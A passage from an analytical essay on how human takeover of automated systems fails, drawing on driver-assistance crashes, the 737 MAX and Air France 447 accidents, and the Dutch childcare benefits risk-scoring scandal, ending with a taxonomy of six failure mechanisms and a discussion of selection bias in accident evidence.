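Early findings can change a great deal before investigators reach a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Tempe crash recorded the operator's statement that she had not been using either of her phones before the crash. Phone records later showed that she had been streaming a television program. Several investigations of driver assistance were still at an early stage in autumn 2026, so they should not yet count as evidence for any particular kind of failure.

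In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices and the openpilot software that runs on them. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the regulator knew of five crashes, two of which reportedly killed three people in total. In some of the crashes, the car reportedly hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. The devices are in more than 30,000 vehicles.

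If the reports are accurate, investigators will need to know whether the system detected the vehicle ahead, whether it warned the driver, and where the driver was looking. In Wang and Zhou's data from similar equipment, the recorded signals sometimes missed a vehicle ahead. A detection failure is therefore plausible, but these data don't establish that one caused any of the crashes.

KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes a California police investigation into a motorway crash in October 2026. A Tesla drove past flares and cones into a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told police that he had been asleep with the Full Self-Driving feature on, in which case he could not have taken over. His statement still needs checking against the car's data, which might also show whether the car had tried to wake him.

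Two other crashes bear on what a car should do when it stops driving. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's filings confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but the company redacted its account of each crash. The cars might have stopped because of a fault, as a deliberate fallback or because of something the driver did, but a stationary car in a live lane is unsafe in any of these cases.

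In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. The finding does not establish why the driver did so. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake is trying to take over safely, while one who wants to go faster is not, but a car that always obeys the pedal responds the same way to both.

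Designers have to decide whether an automated system should be able to resist human input. UN Regulation 157 lets a car resist a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, which might help when the driver is wrong. But in the 737 MAX crashes, the automated system relied on a false sensor reading and kept working against pilots who were right.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud or serious errors in their claims for childcare benefit. Many had to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. There is no cockpit recording for a scandal like this, so the sequence comes from documents and testimony:

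| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The authority begins using a model that scores benefit applications for risk |
| 2014 | It stops payments to hundreds of families who used one childminding agency |
| March 2017 | One of its own legal advisers writes that it acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises its treatment of 232 of these families |
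| 2018 | It stops using nationality in the risk model |
| October 2019 | The country's highest administrative court abandons the strict reading of the law behind many repayments |
| July 2020 | The Dutch Data Protection Authority finds that its use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee finds that the authorities violated fundamental principles of the rule of law |

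The risk model scored each application, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. This was human oversight on paper, but officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

An official could therefore examine the application but not the reason for selecting it. Suppose a file was selected partly because the mother was not Dutch, and it lacked one receipt. The official would see an application flagged as risky, and the missing receipt would seem to confirm the score. Thousands of Dutch parents might have had equally incomplete paperwork, but the official would never have seen their files.

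Careful reviews could make the selection look justified. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 5% of the applications in each group contain errors. The model sends 2% of the Dutch applications and 10% of the non-Dutch ones for review, and within each group it is no better than chance at finding errors. Officials then find ten errors in 200 Dutch files and five in 100 non-Dutch files. Non-Dutch applicants are 9% of the total but account for a third of the errors found. If the model learns from these counts, it may give nationality even more weight. An analyst could detect the problem by comparing the error rates among the reviewed files, which are 5% for both groups.

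The officials also had limited power to correct unfair decisions. For years, the authority read the law as all-or-nothing. If a family received €9,000 towards childcare costs of €12,000 but could prove payment of only €2,500 of the remaining €3,000, it could have to repay the full €9,000 because of the missing €500. An official who thought this unjust had to contend with the authority's policy, which the highest administrative court supported until October 2019.

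The risk model did not cause the whole affair. In the 2014 case, people rather than the model chose whom to pursue. Investigators suspected a childminding agency and treated the parents who used it as a group. The authority stopped the payments before establishing what each family had done. Parents then went without the benefit for months or years while officials decided on their objections.

The internal legal adviser's memo was the closest the affair came to a successful moral takeover. The adviser recognised the injustice, explained it and proposed a remedy more than three years before the parliamentary committee reported, but management did not act. Better information on the reviewers' screens would have helped with the risk model, but it would not have made management follow the adviser's recommendation.

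### Six ways a takeover can fail

These cases involve six mechanisms, and most of the cases involve more than one:

| Mechanism | Clearest example | Also present in |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing request | Uber's system relied on the operator 1.2 seconds before impact | The Dutch case, where nothing alerted officials to unfair selection |
| Lost awareness | The Uber operator was watching her phone | Air France 447, where the captain returned in the middle of a stall |
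| Lost or missing skill | The Air France copilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude | The Tornado shootdown, where training neglected false alarms |
| Confusion over who is in control | The order to bring the Patriot launchers to "ready" let the system fire | Lion Air 610, where the crew did not know that MCAS was moving the tail |
| Harmful takeover | The Air France copilot pulled the nose up | Possibly the Texas crash, depending on why the driver pressed the accelerator |
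| No real authority | Dutch officials worked under an all-or-nothing policy | The Dutch legal adviser, whose warning had no effect |

The Ethiopian crash is harder to classify because the crew apparently identified and used the right switches, but the tail was already badly out of position and the switches could not restore it. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish between stopping a system and correcting its output. The crew had stopped MCAS but still had to undo what it had done. A benefits office that switches off a biased model faces the same problem, because the families it has already pursued still owe the money.

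These failures had different causes, so they call for different remedies. Inattention probably explains only the Uber crash in Tempe, where an earlier alert might have helped the operator. The Air France crew had plenty of alerts but needed a clear diagnosis. More training could help a pilot recognise a stall, but it would not have shown a Dutch official that nationality had raised a score.

Failures of moral supervision are also harder to notice. In the aircraft and the test car, the failure was obvious within minutes. The Dutch authority kept making the same kind of decision for years and recorded those decisions as successful fraud control.

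### Why these cases cannot give failure rates

Investigators choose cases because they ended badly, so the cases cannot show how often takeovers fail. Suppose pilots face 1,000 sudden handovers and the crew is confused in 300 of them. Ten of the confused crews crash, or about 3%, and every other crew lands safely. The accident reports leave out the 290 confused crews who landed safely, so someone who reads only the reports finds confusion every time and may think it almost always fatal.

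The Lion Air flight the day before the crash was one of these missing cases. The crew faced the same fault and overcame it. Under Indonesian rules, the flight counted as a serious incident that required an investigation, but the captain's report left out the most alarming details and the airline treated it as a routine technical problem. Investigators examined this successful takeover only because of the fatal crash the next day.

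Selection distorts the evidence on unfair decisions even more than the evidence on accidents. A crash is hard to hide, but a wrongly refused benefit becomes a scandal only if the people affected discover a pattern and persuade a journalist, an ombudsman or a member of parliament to pursue it. If they don't, there is no case to study. The Dutch affair may therefore be unusual mainly because it came to light.

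A single case can disprove an assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted tail movement, but one well-documented flight showed that competent, licensed pilots might not. To estimate how often pilots fail to do so, airlines would also have to record uneventful handovers, but the BEA found that crews often reported such incidents too imprecisely for anyone to analyse them.
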